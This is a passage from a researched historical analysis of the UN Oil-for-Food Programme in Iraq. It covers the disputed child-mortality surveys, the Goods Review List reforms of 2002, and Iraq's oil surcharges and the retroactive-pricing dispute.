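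Margaret O'Brien Steinfels, a former editor of the Catholic magazine *Commonweal*, defended the sanctions in a reply to Gordon. She argued that the realistic alternative was war, and that Saddam Hussein caused the humanitarian crisis by spending on palaces and the army. The first point is a serious argument for sanctions, but it doesn't justify a hold on a ventilator, which the committee could have released while keeping the embargo. Steinfels also asked whose minutes Gordon had used and why they had emerged, which are reasonable questions about documents from anonymous sources.

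### The surveys of child deaths

Gordon wrote in 2002 that the sanctions had killed an estimated 500,000 children under five. Similar figures come from a survey that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran between February and May 1999. Interviewers asked women aged 15 to 49 who had ever been married to list all their births and say which children had died. The sample covered about 24,000 households in the centre and south and 14,000 in the north. UNICEF supervised the northern part directly, but in the centre and south the Iraqi government supplied the field staff.

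The survey results suggested that mortality in the centre and south rose from 59 deaths per 1,000 births in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. That figure compares the 1990s with a projected improvement, so it is not a count of deaths caused by sanctions. An independent panel checked the survey and found no problems.

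Three large surveys after the 2003 invasion found nothing like this jump. The surveys, in 2004 (21,000 households), 2006 (18,000) and 2011 (36,000), also collected full birth histories. All three put child mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise in 1991. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected that families were leaving out deaths and interviewed every household again, but the rate stayed low. Dyson and Cetorelli of the London School of Economics concluded in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017) that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted.

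The evidence against a doubling of child mortality is strong. Mothers forget or omit some deaths from long ago, but this should lower the figures gradually rather than hide a sudden jump in three separate surveys. The evidence of deliberate fraud is less direct. Dyson and Cetorelli call the fraud "beyond doubt", but can't say whether the falsification happened during the interviews or when the data were entered.

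In 2005, Volcker's working group already suspected tampering, but its own figures do not match the later surveys either. It estimated child mortality in 1990 at about 85 per 1,000, and extra deaths between 1991 and 1995 at up to 68,000. It found no reliable estimate for the years of the programme, so it could not say how many lives the programme had saved.

The 1999 survey would not have measured the effect of the holds even if its data were sound. Most of the rise it reported came in 1991, more than five years before the first goods arrived under the programme.

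### How much of the harm came from the holds?

Nutrition data give a better picture of these years. According to the working group, the average food supply had fallen below 2,000 kilocalories per person a day by 1994–95 and rose to between 2,500 and 3,000 once the programme's food arrived. In the centre and south, the share of young children with stunted growth rose from about 18 percent in 1991 to more than 30 percent in 1996, then fell to about 22 percent by 1999. The group estimated that 360,000 fewer children were malnourished in 2000 than would have been without the programme. Diets remained poor in quality, and anaemia probably increased among women and young children.

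Water-borne disease followed a different course. Reported dysentery fell between 1996 and 1998 but rose again between 1999 and 2001, which the working group thought was probably due to drought and to scarce, contaminated water. Holds were rare on food contracts but common on water and electricity contracts. This contrast suggests that the holds mattered, but other causes could also explain it. Bombing in 1991 had wrecked the power and water plants, and more than half of the water and sanitation workforce left between 1990 and 1996 as the value of their pay collapsed. The working group also found that the programme gave infrastructure a low priority even where no dual-use question arose. Iraq's economy had been shrinking since the war with Iran, and real output per person fell by 57 percent between 1980 and 1988, according to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*.

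The three northern governorates offer a possible comparison, because UN agencies did the buying there and holds were extremely rare. In July 2001, only $273,495 of the agencies' contracts was on hold, against $1.7 billion approved. For contracts signed by the Iraqi government, $3.3 billion was on hold, against $24 billion approved. The agencies also bought power equipment, so the difference probably had a lot to do with who would control the goods. Child malnutrition fell faster in the north after 1996, but it had been falling there since 1991. The north was also outside Saddam Hussein's control and had UN staff running its projects, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of the holds by comparing it with the rest of Iraq.

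By early 2002 the programme was also short of money, partly because of a dispute over oil prices. Approved contracts worth $1.6 billion were waiting for funds, and Sevan calculated that lifting every hold would raise the shortfall to $6.9 billion. Lifting the holds then would have let Iraq put urgent purchases such as generators first, but there would not have been enough money for all the contracts.

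## What did the Goods Review List of 2002 change?

From July 2002, contracts for ordinary civilian goods no longer went to the 661 Committee. UN weapons experts checked each contract against the Goods Review List (GRL), a catalogue of about 300 pages, and referred only listed items to the committee. Indefinite holds ended, and within eight months about $2 billion of contracts that had been on hold were approved. By then, however, contracts worth $3.5 billion were stuck because the experts wanted more technical detail from the suppliers.

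### From "smart sanctions" to Resolution 1409

In early 2001 the United States and Britain began promoting "smart sanctions" on Iraq, which would let civilian goods through more easily and focus on weapons and smuggling. On 1 June 2001 the Security Council said it intended to consider new arrangements along these lines. Members wanted to speed up civilian imports, improve controls on prohibited goods and stop Iraq from earning oil money outside the escrow account, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months* (2001).

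They could not agree on a text that month. The United States wanted to extend the Oil-for-Food Programme by only one month, instead of the usual six, to keep up the pressure for a deal. It got Russia to drop its objection by releasing its holds on $700 million of contracts, many of them Russian. The extra month passed without agreement, and the Council extended the programme under the old rules until the end of November.

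Resolution 1382, of 29 November 2001, contained a draft list and draft procedures, which the Council undertook to put into force on 30 May 2002 after any refinements. The refinements were substantial. The final version set a deadline for the committee to decide on listed items and treated silence as approval, neither of which was in the draft. But it also weakened a safeguard. The draft required UN officials to assess for the committee the humanitarian effects of approving or refusing each listed item, and the risk that Iraq would divert it to military use. The final version required this assessment only if the exporting government or UN agency asked for it.

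The Council unanimously adopted the final version on 14 May 2002 as Resolution 1409, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002). All five permanent members co-sponsored it, along with Bulgaria and Norway. Syria voted in favour but complained that its own proposals, including one to end political blocking of contracts, had not been accepted. The Council had also set out in 2001 to deal with smuggling, but the resolution contained no new measures against it.

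### The reversal

Under Resolution 661, a country could not sell goods to Iraq unless an exception applied, and the green list of 1999 had only widened the exceptions. Resolution 1409 reversed this default. Governments could now permit the sale of any goods except items on the Goods Review List that the committee had not approved and military goods, which stayed banned.

A harmless product left off the green list by mistake went to the committee and might wait for months. But Iraq could buy a dangerous product mistakenly left off the GRL, so governments worried about Iraqi weapons had a strong reason to make the GRL long and detailed.

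Suppliers still had to apply for each contract, and UN staff still examined every application. The main difference for the United States and Britain was that they could no longer stop goods that weren't on the list. Committee members could ask for copies of approved applications and received them within three working days of the approval, but "for information purposes only".

### How the list defined an item

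The US mission submitted the final *Goods review list* (UN Security Council, 2002) to the Security Council on 3 May 2002. The list has chemical, biological, missile, nuclear and conventional sections. The conventional section takes up more than half the pages and fills the gap left by the 1051 list. Most entries specify a product's size, material or performance, so that an expert can check the entry against the supplier's specifications.

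Pumps are a good example because they had so often been on hold. Entry C.10.4.2 covers several sealed designs, such as magnetic-drive and diaphragm pumps, if they are corrosion resistant and can move at least 0.01 cubic metres (10 litres) of liquid a minute. That is roughly the flow of a kitchen tap, so the size limit excludes very little. The material matters much more, because a pump counts as corrosion resistant only if every surface that touches the liquid is made of certain materials, including glass, titanium, fluoropolymers such as Teflon, and alloys with more than 40 percent nickel. The list therefore excludes ordinary cast-iron water pumps but may include a titanium pump that could handle the ingredients of nerve gas.

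In the biological section, fermenters that hold 50 litres or more need review. So do vaccines against most of the human and animal germs on an attached list, which includes anthrax, cholera and typhoid but not hepatitis, tetanus or diphtheria. The infant vaccines that the United States had put on hold in 2001 would therefore have passed without going to the committee.

For computers, the list uses a formula. Each computing element, roughly a processor, gets a rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The rating is the element's speed multiplied by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the number of bits it handles at once. A 64-bit operation therefore counts in full and a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds. For a machine whose elements share memory, the combined rating is normally

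CTP = TP₁ + 0.75 × (TP₂ + TP₃ + … + TPₙ),

where TP₁ is the rating of the fastest element, TP₂ to TPₙ are the ratings of the others, and CTP stands for "composite theoretical performance". Computers above 28,000 Mtops needed review. Suppose each element is rated at 5,000. A machine with seven of them scores 27,500 and passes, while a machine with eight scores 31,250 and goes to the committee. The drafters did not add up the ratings of computers joined only by a local network, so a buyer could link two seven-element machines and stay below the limit.

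The list still required some judgement despite its precise numbers. Some laboratory centrifuges, for instance, were listed only if they were "designed for use with biological material", and a manufacturer's brochure might not show whether they were.

### A listed pump's route through the system

Suppose a company wants to sell titanium pumps to an Iraqi water-treatment plant in autumn 2002, and the pumps match entry C.10.4.2. The table shows the time limits under Resolution 1409.

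| Stage | Who acts | Working days | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and registering the application | OIP | 10 | No automatic approval |
| Comparing the goods with the list | UNMOVIC and IAEA | 10 | Approved |
| Asking for reconsideration | Exporting government or UN agency | 10 | Goes to the committee |
| Deciding on the listed item | 661 Committee | 10 | Approved |

The process takes up to 40 working days if nobody asks a question. When the experts identify the pumps as a listed item, OIP notifies the company through its government's mission. *Reconsideration Procedures* (UN Office of the Iraq Programme) lists the company's options. It can supply new information and ask the experts to look again, but their second decision is final. It can remove the pumps from the contract or replace them with a model that is not on the list. It can also let the application go to the committee,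 either immediately or after UN officials have assessed the consequences of a refusal.

The company could also ask for immediate approval of everything else in the contract, so one doubtful item no longer had to hold up a whole shipment. No supplier used this option in the first four months. Many may have preferred to wait, since a pumping station, for example, is not much use without its pumps.

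The committee could approve the pumps, approve them with conditions, refuse them or ask for more information. It still decided under its existing procedures, so a single member could stop an item. But if the committee did not act within ten working days, the pumps were approved, so an undecided member could no longer hold up a contract by doing nothing. The experts had to give the committee written reasons for classifying an item as listed, and the committee had to explain any refusal to the exporting government. The government then had 30 working days to appeal with new information. The committee had to answer within five working days, and its answer was final, although the supplier could start again with a new or amended contract.

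The review period was suspended when OIP, the experts or the committee asked the supplier for missing information. The supplier had 90 days to provide it. If it did not, OIP classed the application as "supplier-inactive", and after another 90 days the application lapsed. Once the supplier answered, the experts had 10 more working days to review the application, or the committee had 20. The procedures did not limit how many times the experts could ask for information. A contract could therefore still take many months, although the delay now had to follow from a specific request.

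### What happened to the old holds

When the new system started, 2,202 contracts worth more than $5.4 billion were on hold. OIP divided them into two categories under paragraph 18 of the procedures, reproduced in *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List* (2002). Category A held contracts that UNMOVIC had found to contain goods on the 1051 list, and older ones that a committee member had assessed in the same way. OIP returned these to the exporting governments, which could resubmit them as new applications. OIP sent everything else, category B, to the experts for a fresh review.

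The UN Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP) made the first approvals in July 2002, for only 14 contracts worth $7.62 million, according to UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002). In early August, OIP expected to finish recirculating category B contracts by mid-September, after which, it said, "there will no longer be contracts on hold".

That was formally true. By the end of October OIP had returned or recirculated all the old holds, but the experts had cleared only 760 contracts, worth about $1 billion. They had sent questions about another 1,006, worth over $3.3 billion, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (2002). By the end of December they had cleared 969 contracts and were still waiting for answers on 753, according to the *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (UN Security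 Council, 2003).

These figures are also a rough test of the old holds. Of the 1,860 contracts the experts had reassessed by the end of 2002, only 119 were known to contain a listed item. The experts had found no listed items in about 89 percent of the contracts they had settled, a figure that excludes contracts with unanswered questions. The cleared goods included medicines, generators, pumps, water-treatment equipment and vehicles.

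The test is biased in favour of the critics of the holds. OIP had already removed the category A contracts, which were the most likely to contain listed goods, and some of the unanswered questions probably concerned sensitive equipment. The experts also could not test the holds that the United States had placed on suspected front companies, because the GRL covered only goods. Even so, the United States itself had submitted the list, and hundreds of the contracts that had been on hold contained no listed goods.

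### Results by February 2003

The UN Office of the Iraq Programme published the following results for 21 February 2003, about four weeks before the invasion.

| Outcome | Contracts | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed item found, approved | 4,364 | $6.6 billion | 59.7% |
| More technical information needed | 1,132 | $3.5 billion | 32.1% |
| One or more listed items found | 275 | $1.0 billion | 9.1% |
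| All contracts processed | 5,814 | $11.0 billion | – |

The categories in OIP's figures do not add up exactly to the totals. The results look better when measured by number of contracts instead of value, with 75 percent approved and 19 percent waiting for information. The contracts that were not approved were larger than average, as with the old holds.

The committee had reviewed 136 of the 275 contracts with listed items. It had approved 30, worth $15 million out of $297 million, and refused most of the others. Forty of the refused contracts had lapsed because the supplier did not appeal in time, and 37 refusals were still open to appeal. The committee had rejected another 25 because of a "high risk of diversion to military use". Some of these contracts would probably have been put on hold under the old rules, but a member with doubts now had to ask a question or refuse. The refusals made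 up less than 2 percent of all the contracts the UN had processed.

Most of the listed items were heavy vehicles. The experts also found veterinary vaccines, corrosion-resistant pumps, respirators, and testing and control equipment. A heavy lorry or an animal vaccine can be bought for purely civilian use and still match an entry on the list. David Cortright of the Fourth Freedom Forum, a disarmament group, was therefore too optimistic when he told the broadcaster RFE/RL (2002), as the Council adopted the list, that "there will be no restriction on the civilian goods" Iraq could import.

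Annan reported favourably on the new system in November 2002. He wrote that everyone involved now knew how long each step would take, and that actual processing times were well within the limits. The experts applied consistent criteria, so OIP could approve many goods that the committee had often put on hold. Because fewer items needed checking after delivery, UN observers could follow each one more thoroughly. Annan was partly judging his own staff's work, after only four months, but the approval figures support him on the main points. He also admitted that the Secretariat could not always tell the banks that goods had arrived within the required five working days.

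OIP also gained a faster route for basic goods. It proposed a list of 5,991 items that were plainly not on the GRL, and in October 2002 the committee accepted all but 103 of them. From 1 November OIP could approve contracts for the accepted items without consulting the weapons experts, as it explained in *"Fast Track" Procedures* (UN Office of the Iraq Programme). The descriptions in a contract had to match the list exactly, and a contract that included any other item, even a free one, had to go through the normal review. By the end of the year OIP had approved 198 applications this way, worth $327 million and mostly for food and health supplies.

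The old rules still applied to purchases outside the programme, so these provide a comparison. Applications to sell Iraq civilian goods that would not be paid for from the escrow account went directly to the committee, without review by UNMOVIC or the IAEA. According to the UN Security Council, the committee processed 8,898 such applications in 2002. It approved 43 percent, put 9 percent on hold and blocked 47 percent.

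Many of these applications were probably speculative. Their combined value was about $41 billion, far more than Iraq had received in six years of the programme, so the approval rates of the two systems are not directly comparable. Annan nevertheless thought the lack of expert review had led to many unnecessary holds and blocks, which members rarely lifted later. He suggested that the Council extend the GRL procedures to these purchases.

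### Was the queue cleared or moved?

By 21 February 2003, OIP had approved 1,079 contracts from the old backlog, worth just over $2 billion. These were about half of the old holds by number and 37 percent by value. Most of the rest had moved from the committee's queue to the experts' queue. At the end of 2002, contracts from the backlog worth almost $2.6 billion were waiting for suppliers to answer the experts' questions, and by February newer contracts were waiting too.

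The reason for the delay had also changed. In early 2002 most long-delayed contracts had been waiting for a committee member to decide. Now suppliers had to provide more information before the review could restart. Some had presumably already answered American questions and now faced new ones. UN experts had to compare the goods with hundreds of pages of technical limits, so they needed details, such as the nickel content of a pump, that a contract signed in 2000 was unlikely to include.

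Annan said in November that the increase in unanswered questions was expected, given how many old contracts the experts were reviewing at once, and that it would take three to six months to judge the problem properly. The number of old holds waiting for information fell by a quarter in the last two months of 2002, which supports his explanation. Because the war interrupted the process, nobody can say how many of the remaining contracts would have passed. Some would have lapsed after 180 days without an answer, which would have shortened the queue without delivering any goods or establishing that they were dangerous.

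Approval did not guarantee delivery either. In the summer of 2002, OIP approved about the first $25 million of contracts that had been on hold, but could not fund them. In February 2003, $4.6 billion in approved contracts was unfunded because Iraq was selling too little oil. The political obstacle had been removed too late to help much with contracts like these.

### The tightening of December 2002

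Technical limits alone could not solve the problem of excess capacity, which Jonathan Tucker, a former UN weapons inspector, raised in May 2002. He told RFE/RL that Iraq's capacity to make vaccines had been much greater than its domestic needs, which had aroused suspicion that it was a cover for biological weapons. A limit on the size of each fermenter does not stop a buyer from ordering many small ones. Medicines raise the same problem, since a hospital and an army can use the same drug and only the quantity may look suspicious.

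On 30 December, the Council adopted *Resolution 1454* (UN Security Council, 2002), which made the review of certain products depend on the quantity ordered. OIP was to work out normal rates of civilian consumption for these products, which included stronger doses of the nerve gas antidote atropine, the antibiotics ciprofloxacin and doxycycline, and organophosphate pesticides. The Secretariat would approve orders within those rates, and larger orders would go to the committee. The committee could also ask Iraq to explain apparent stockpiling and ask OIP to investigate.

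The resolution also lowered many technical limits. Shakers for biological material now needed review above 25 litres instead of 250, and batch centrifuges from 10 litres instead of 25. Lorries needed review if they had any of several features, such as all-wheel drive, a payload of 20 tons or an engine of at least 370 horsepower. Many ordinary civilian lorries have at least one of these. Heavy vehicles were already the most common listed items, so this change was likely to send more contracts to the committee.

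Russia and Syria abstained, so the reform lost the unanimous support it had in May. Weapons inspectors had returned to Iraq in November and could again check how it was using its imports, yet the Council was tightening control over what could enter. Several of the additions, such as satellite navigation jammers and heavy-duty military tyres, would have been useful to Iraqi forces in a war, and the United States was preparing for one. The Council gave the Secretary-General sixty days to develop the consumption rates, a period that ended less than three weeks before the invasion began.

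## How did Iraq take surcharges on its oil, and what did retroactive pricing do?

Iraq took surcharges by selling oil a little below its market value and making buyers pay it part of the difference outside the escrow account. It collected about $229 million this way between September 2000 and September 2002. The 661 Committee knew of the demand by December 2000 but could not agree on a remedy. From October 2001 the United States and Britain refused to approve the price until tankers had loaded, a practice known as retroactive pricing. Iraq dropped the surcharge eleven months later. In the meantime its exports under the programme fell by more than half, and the programme lost billions of dollars.

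### Who set the price

Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization (SOMO) proposed an official selling price, usually once a month for the month ahead. The price was a formula based on the market price of a benchmark crude at the destination, such as West Texas Intermediate for the United States or Brent for Europe, minus a discount that reflected the Iraqi oil's quality, demand and destination. The official price therefore moved with the market, and disputes were about the size of the discount.

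Oil overseers, independent experts based at UN headquarters, checked each proposed price for the committee. According to Volcker and colleagues, they compared it with prices in trade journals, asked their contacts in the industry and discussed it with SOMO by telephone. The price had to be low enough to attract buyers but still a fair market value. The committee then decided on the proposal under its no-objection procedure.

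The rules called for at least four overseers. Two of the first four had left by June 1998, and the United States and China could not agree on replacements. From June 1999 the only overseer was Alexandre Kramar, a Russian economist who had less experience selling crude oil than any of his former colleagues. The Security Council eventually let the Secretary-General choose, and in August 2000 he appointed Michel Tellings of the Netherlands and Morten Buur-Jensen of Denmark. Iraq began asking for surcharges at about the same time.

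SOMO's standard contract required buyers to refine the oil themselves and forbade them to resell it, which could have made the scheme much harder. But the committee never made these terms a condition of approval. When Italy asked in August 1996 whether buyers could resell Iraqi oil, the chairman answered that Resolution 986 did not prohibit it. Maurice Lorenz, the first American overseer, later told Volcker and colleagues that he had not known about the clause and "felt embarrassed".

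### Where the margin went

Suppose a Texas refinery will pay $23.00 for a barrel of Iraqi crude. The overseers thought a trader should earn about five cents a barrel, so a fair official price would be $22.95. If SOMO wins approval for a lower official price of $22.60, there are 40 cents to share. The table uses a surcharge of 30 cents, Iraq's usual rate for oil going to the United States.

| | Fair official price | Official price too low |
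|---|---|---|
| Refinery pays | $23.00 | $23.00 |
| Escrow account receives | $22.95 | $22.60 |
| Iraq receives secretly | – | $0.30 |
| Middlemen keep | $0.05 | $0.10 |

On an average cargo of about 1.5 million barrels, the escrow account would lose $525,000, Iraq would gain $450,000 in cash and the middlemen would double their profit.

Giving up 35 cents to get 30 could make sense for Iraq. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme reported in 2002 that only 59 percent of the oil money paid for goods in central and southern Iraq. The 35 cents would therefore have bought about 21 cents' worth of goods there, all subject to UN review, while Iraq could spend the 30 cents on anything.

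### Oil for political friends

Even before Iraq demanded a share of the margin, it benefited because the margin made the right to buy its oil valuable. From 1998 the Oil Ministry gave "allocations" of oil to people it thought could help end the sanctions. They included politicians, former diplomats, journalists, lobbyists and, Volcker and colleagues concluded, Benon Sevan, the head of OIP. The recipient, who didn't need a tanker or a refinery, named a company to sign the contract with SOMO. An established trader then bought the oil at a premium over the official price, and part of that premium went to the recipient.

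Iraq had first tried the same approach on the United States. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the Volcker inquiry's last main report, Iraqi leaders gave oil to American companies early on, hoping to soften Washington's attitude, and switched to Russian companies when they saw no change. In *Oil for What?* (2005), a statistical study of the contracts for underpriced oil, Heaton found that countries with seats on the Security Council received more of these contracts. He cautioned that it may never be possible to prove that Iraq was buying votes.

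In November 1998 the trade journal *Platts Oilgram News* warned that low prices and unknown middlemen could let Iraq collect kickbacks. Lorenz, who had recently retired, had confirmed to its reporter that the oil was too cheap. OIP sent the article to the two remaining overseers. Kramar dismissed it as "groundless allegations", partly because of what he had heard about the reporter from David Chalmers, a Texas oil trader who bought Iraqi oil and often pressed the overseers for lower prices. Nobody at the UN called Lorenz. Volcker and colleagues found no sign that the article reached the committee.

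### The demand

The surcharge apparently began with a mistake about how much traders earned. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Report on Illegal Surcharges on Oil-for-Food Contracts* (2005) gives a senior Iraqi official's account of how it happened. The head of Iraq's Military Industrial Commission told Saddam Hussein that traders were making about ten percent of the oil price, when they usually made a few cents a barrel. Saddam ordered the Oil Ministry to recover the ten percent, about $2.50 on a $25 barrel. The oil minister, Amer Rashid, persuaded him to let a group of ministers set the rate, and they chose ten cents a barrel.

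Many buyers ignored Iraq's demand for a surcharge because it came in the middle of a phase. In early November Rashid asked the UN to let buyers pay 1.5 euros a barrel into a SOMO account, to cover the cost of running the oil industry. The United States, Britain and France rejected any payment outside the escrow account. Iraq then made the surcharge compulsory, raised it to fifty cents a barrel from 1 December and proposed an unusually low official price so that buyers could afford it.

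Rashid also approached Tellings, who was visiting Iraq that month, and suggested he have dinner with a SOMO official to discuss how he could help with prices. Rashid added that "we don't forget our friends". Tellings took this as a bribe offer and declined. The overseers rejected the low price, and exports stopped for the first twelve days of December.

Most established buyers refused to pay the surcharge. By late February 2001 the overseers estimated that Iraq had exported at least 100 million barrels less than it could have since the start of December, costing the programme about $2.2 billion. Iraq reduced the surcharge to 25 or 30 cents, depending on the destination, and sales recovered, though probably later than mid-February, the date the Senate staff give. Al Bawaba's *UN diplomat* (2002) reports that the second week of February had the lowest exports of any week in which Iraq sold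 oil, at 1.6 million barrels. Volcker and colleagues put the return to near-normal levels at the end of the phase, in June.

### The new buyers

After the regular buyers withdrew, four trading firms (Bayoil, Taurus, Glencore and Vitol) played a much larger part in the market. They bought mainly through intermediary companies. In the phase that began in December 2000, firms registered in Liechtenstein signed contracts for 17.3 percent of Iraq's oil, more than Russian firms did.

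Buur-Jensen told the committee that many of the companies signing contracts had "no equipment beyond a fax machine and a telephone". Their representatives made a short visit to Baghdad and then offered the oil to trading companies at the official price plus a premium. The trading companies, or sometimes the refiners, put up the money and hired the ship. The UN could not tell from a contract who was really buying the oil or who was profiting from it.

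Most surcharges went to bank accounts in Jordan and Lebanon, often in the names of SOMO officials. Nearly a third arrived as cash at Iraqi embassies. The embassy in Moscow took in more than $52 million, and Iraqi diplomats carried the money to Baghdad in diplomatic pouches on charter flights. The Russian politician Vladimir Zhirinovsky, who held oil allocations, settled his debt by giving the embassy a building in Moscow, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

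Oil companies protected themselves with a contract clause in which the seller declared that nobody had paid a surcharge. The inquiry found that the clause made no visible difference, since almost everyone in the market knew that Iraq would not sell oil without a surcharge.

### How much did Iraq collect?

SOMO kept records of what each buyer owed and paid, and the Senate staff added them up by phase.

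| Phase | Rate per barrel | Barrels (millions) | Owed ($ millions) | Paid ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2000 | 10¢ | 186 | 18.6 | 11.2 |
| December 2000 to June 2001 | 25–30¢ | 292 | 81.6 | 72.2 |
| July to November 2001 | 25–30¢ | 301 | 85.7 | 82.2 |
| December 2001 to May 2002 | 25–30¢ | 229 | 64.1 | 54.0 |
| From 30 May 2002 | 15¢ | 89 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| Total | | 1,097 | 263.3 | 228.0 |

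Volcker and colleagues arrive at nearly the same total, $228.8 million. The Senate staff estimate that 52 percent of the surcharge money came from oil that ended up in the United States. They saw no evidence that American refiners knew a surcharge had been paid on a particular cargo, but found that the US Treasury office responsible for enforcing sanctions had given the matter a low priority, partly because it regarded the programme as the UN's responsibility.

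*Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2006) estimates the bribes from oil prices instead of Iraqi records. It compares the price of Iraqi oil with that of close substitutes before and during the programme, and treats a fall in the relative price of Iraqi oil as a sign that Iraq was underpricing it to attract bribes. Its central estimate is that Iraq collected $1.3 billion in bribes, which is 2 percent of its oil revenue and more than five times what SOMO recorded.

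The surcharge years alone cannot account for $1.3 billion. That would be about $1.19 a barrel on the 1.1 billion barrels in the table, but the overseers reported in February 2001 that middlemen were asking for premiums of only 20 to 70 cents. Averaged over all 3.4 billion barrels that Iraq sold, it is a more believable 38 cents. But Iraq would then have to have collected most of the bribes when it had no formal surcharge, and Volcker and colleagues found no surcharge policy before late 2000.

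The estimate is probably better evidence that Iraq sold oil cheaply than that buyers paid bribes. Iraq also used low prices to reward political friends, who might pay nothing back, and the price alone doesn't show whether a buyer paid a bribe. The comparison also assumes that Iraqi oil would otherwise have kept its old price relative to similar oil. After six years of sanctions, buyers may have wanted a larger discount because of the delays and legal risks.

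### Nine months without agreement

On 13 December 2000 all three overseers told the committee that buyers were reporting demands for a surcharge. The United States proposed a written warning to every buyer. Russia objected that there was "no official confirmation", and the British delegate replied that it would be "naive" to expect one from Iraq. Russia soon dropped its objection. On 15 December the overseers faxed buyers, telling them not to pay, but Iraq continued to collect the surcharge.

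In February 2001 Buur-Jensen suggested admitting only buyers with trading experience and about $100 million in assets. The next month the United States proposed that every buyer register again and prove its creditworthiness. France, Russia and China objected. France later said it could support the idea as part of a package that also dealt with contracts on hold. Russia said the committee had no evidence of a violation, although the French delegate had already described how one trader paid his surcharges.

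Governments could have screened their own companies without waiting for the committee, but few changed anything. A French official told Volcker and colleagues that Britain had registered 100 of the 735 approved buyers, many of them unknown individuals. When he suggested removing some, the British answered that their rules did not allow it. A British official said they first needed evidence of wrongdoing.

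That summer the committee argued over how far ahead to fix the price. Traders gained if the market rose after the committee had approved a month's formula, while SOMO could ask for a lower price if the market fell. Between December 2000 and July 2001 SOMO asked for nineteen reductions and only three increases. In August Britain said it would approve prices for only ten days at a time, and then joined the United States in proposing fifteen. France and Norway supported more frequent adjustments. Russia and China opposed the British move, and Russia also argued that the overseers "had no authority to monitor the profits of the oil companies".

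The Security Council took up the dispute on 24 September but did not settle it either. The French ambassador suggested that the committee decide by majority vote from then on, but nobody responded.

### How retroactive pricing worked

In October 2001, at the suggestion of one of the overseers, the United States and Britain stopped trying to change the rules. Instead, they placed a hold on each month's price formula and lifted it only at the end of the month, when they could compare SOMO's proposal with what the market had done. Tankers could still load in the meantime. The two governments first did this for oil going to Europe and the United States, and extended it to Asia in May 2002. Because the committee worked by consensus, Russia and China could not force them to approve a price earlier. The same rule had previously let Russia block a shorter pricing period.

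Under retroactive pricing, the trader in the earlier example might load oil hoping to pay $22.60 a barrel, then learn weeks later that the official price was $22.95. The refinery would still pay $23.00, so after a 30-cent surcharge the trader would lose 25 cents a barrel, or $375,000 on an average cargo. Honest buyers faced the same uncertainty, since they too had to take the oil before they knew its price.

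Iraq still collected about $62 million, or 27 percent of its surcharge total, in the two phases that began after retroactive pricing was introduced. Premiums shrank but did not disappear, because the companies holding contracts had no obligation to collect the oil. In March 2002 the overseers reported that these companies were leaving it in Iraq unless they could sell it at a premium of 30 to 45 cents. Exports fell as a result.

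| Period | Average exports, barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Week to 12 October 2001 | 2.1 million |
| May 2002 | 1,012,000 |
| June 2002 | 835,000 |
| July 2002 | 962,000 |
| Week to 6 September 2002 | 371,000 |
| Week to 20 September 2002 | 1.9 million |
| Week to 18 October 2002 | 3.03 million |
| Week to 25 October 2002 | 729,000 |
| Week to 21 February 2003 | 1.7 million |

These figures come from the weekly updates of the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP). In a footnote, Volcker and colleagues mistakenly give daily averages as weekly totals, writing that exports rose from 371,000 barrels "for the week" ending 6 September to 3 million for the week ending 18 October. OIP reported weekly totals of 2.6 million and 21.2 million barrels.

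### Who was to blame for the lost exports?

Iraq and Russia blamed retroactive pricing for the fall in exports. SOMO complained that its customers were in "a state of uncertainty" and were cancelling or delaying tankers. In July 2002, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Iraqi foreign minister Naji Sabri said the policy had made revenue plunge and kept Iraqis from buying essential goods. China also opposed the policy. The United States and Britain replied that exports had fallen because Iraq would not give up the surcharge, which made its oil unprofitable for buyers at a fair price. They also argued that any excess profit belonged in the escrow account.

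Sevan avoided taking sides in public. In August he wrote to the committee expressing "grave concern" about the fall in exports and asked its members and Iraq to settle the pricing dispute. The next month he told the Security Council, in a statement reproduced by the Global Policy Forum, that the programme had lost $3.2 billion since the start of June. The estimate is based on the assumption that Iraq could otherwise have exported 2.1 million barrels a day, roughly what it had been selling when retroactive pricing began. Even half that loss would be several times what Iraq collected in surcharges over two years.

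That summer Britain proposed a compromise that would have let established companies buy oil at a price fixed in advance if they collected everything they had contracted for. This would have spared reliable buyers uncertainty about the price and stopped others from leaving oil behind when the premium was too low. China considered the plan too strict, other permanent members had their own objections, and the committee never adopted it.

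On 19 August the Russian delegate finally acknowledged the surcharges in the committee. He said Iraq had imposed them because the Council had for years ignored the cost of maintaining its oil industry, and that Iraq would stop if the committee approved cash for the industry and ended retroactive pricing. Iraq's complaint about costs had some merit. When a Belarusian company claimed more than $546,000 for loading delays, the United States and Britain wanted Iraq to pay from its own funds, although France pointed out that any money from outside the Oil-for-Food programme would be illegal.

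The committee did not accept the Russian offer, but Iraq dropped the surcharge in September anyway. Exports rose to 1.9 million barrels a day within weeks, even though retroactive pricing remained in force, as it would until the programme ended. This strongly supports the American and British view that the surcharge had been keeping buyers away. But exports fell sharply again in late October, so uncertainty about the price, or some other problem, may still have deterred some buyers.

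The shortage of money outlasted the surcharge. In February 2003, 2,460 contracts worth $4.6 billion were unfunded, including $735 million for agriculture and $475 million for electricity, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP). OIP traced the shortfall to the phase that began in June 2000, more than a year before retroactive pricing. The unfunded total had been $2.2 billion in early September 2002. It then more than doubled while exports were recovering, partly because OIP was approving contracts from the old backlog faster than Iraq was earning the money to pay for them.

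## What did the Volcker inquiry establish, and what followed from it?

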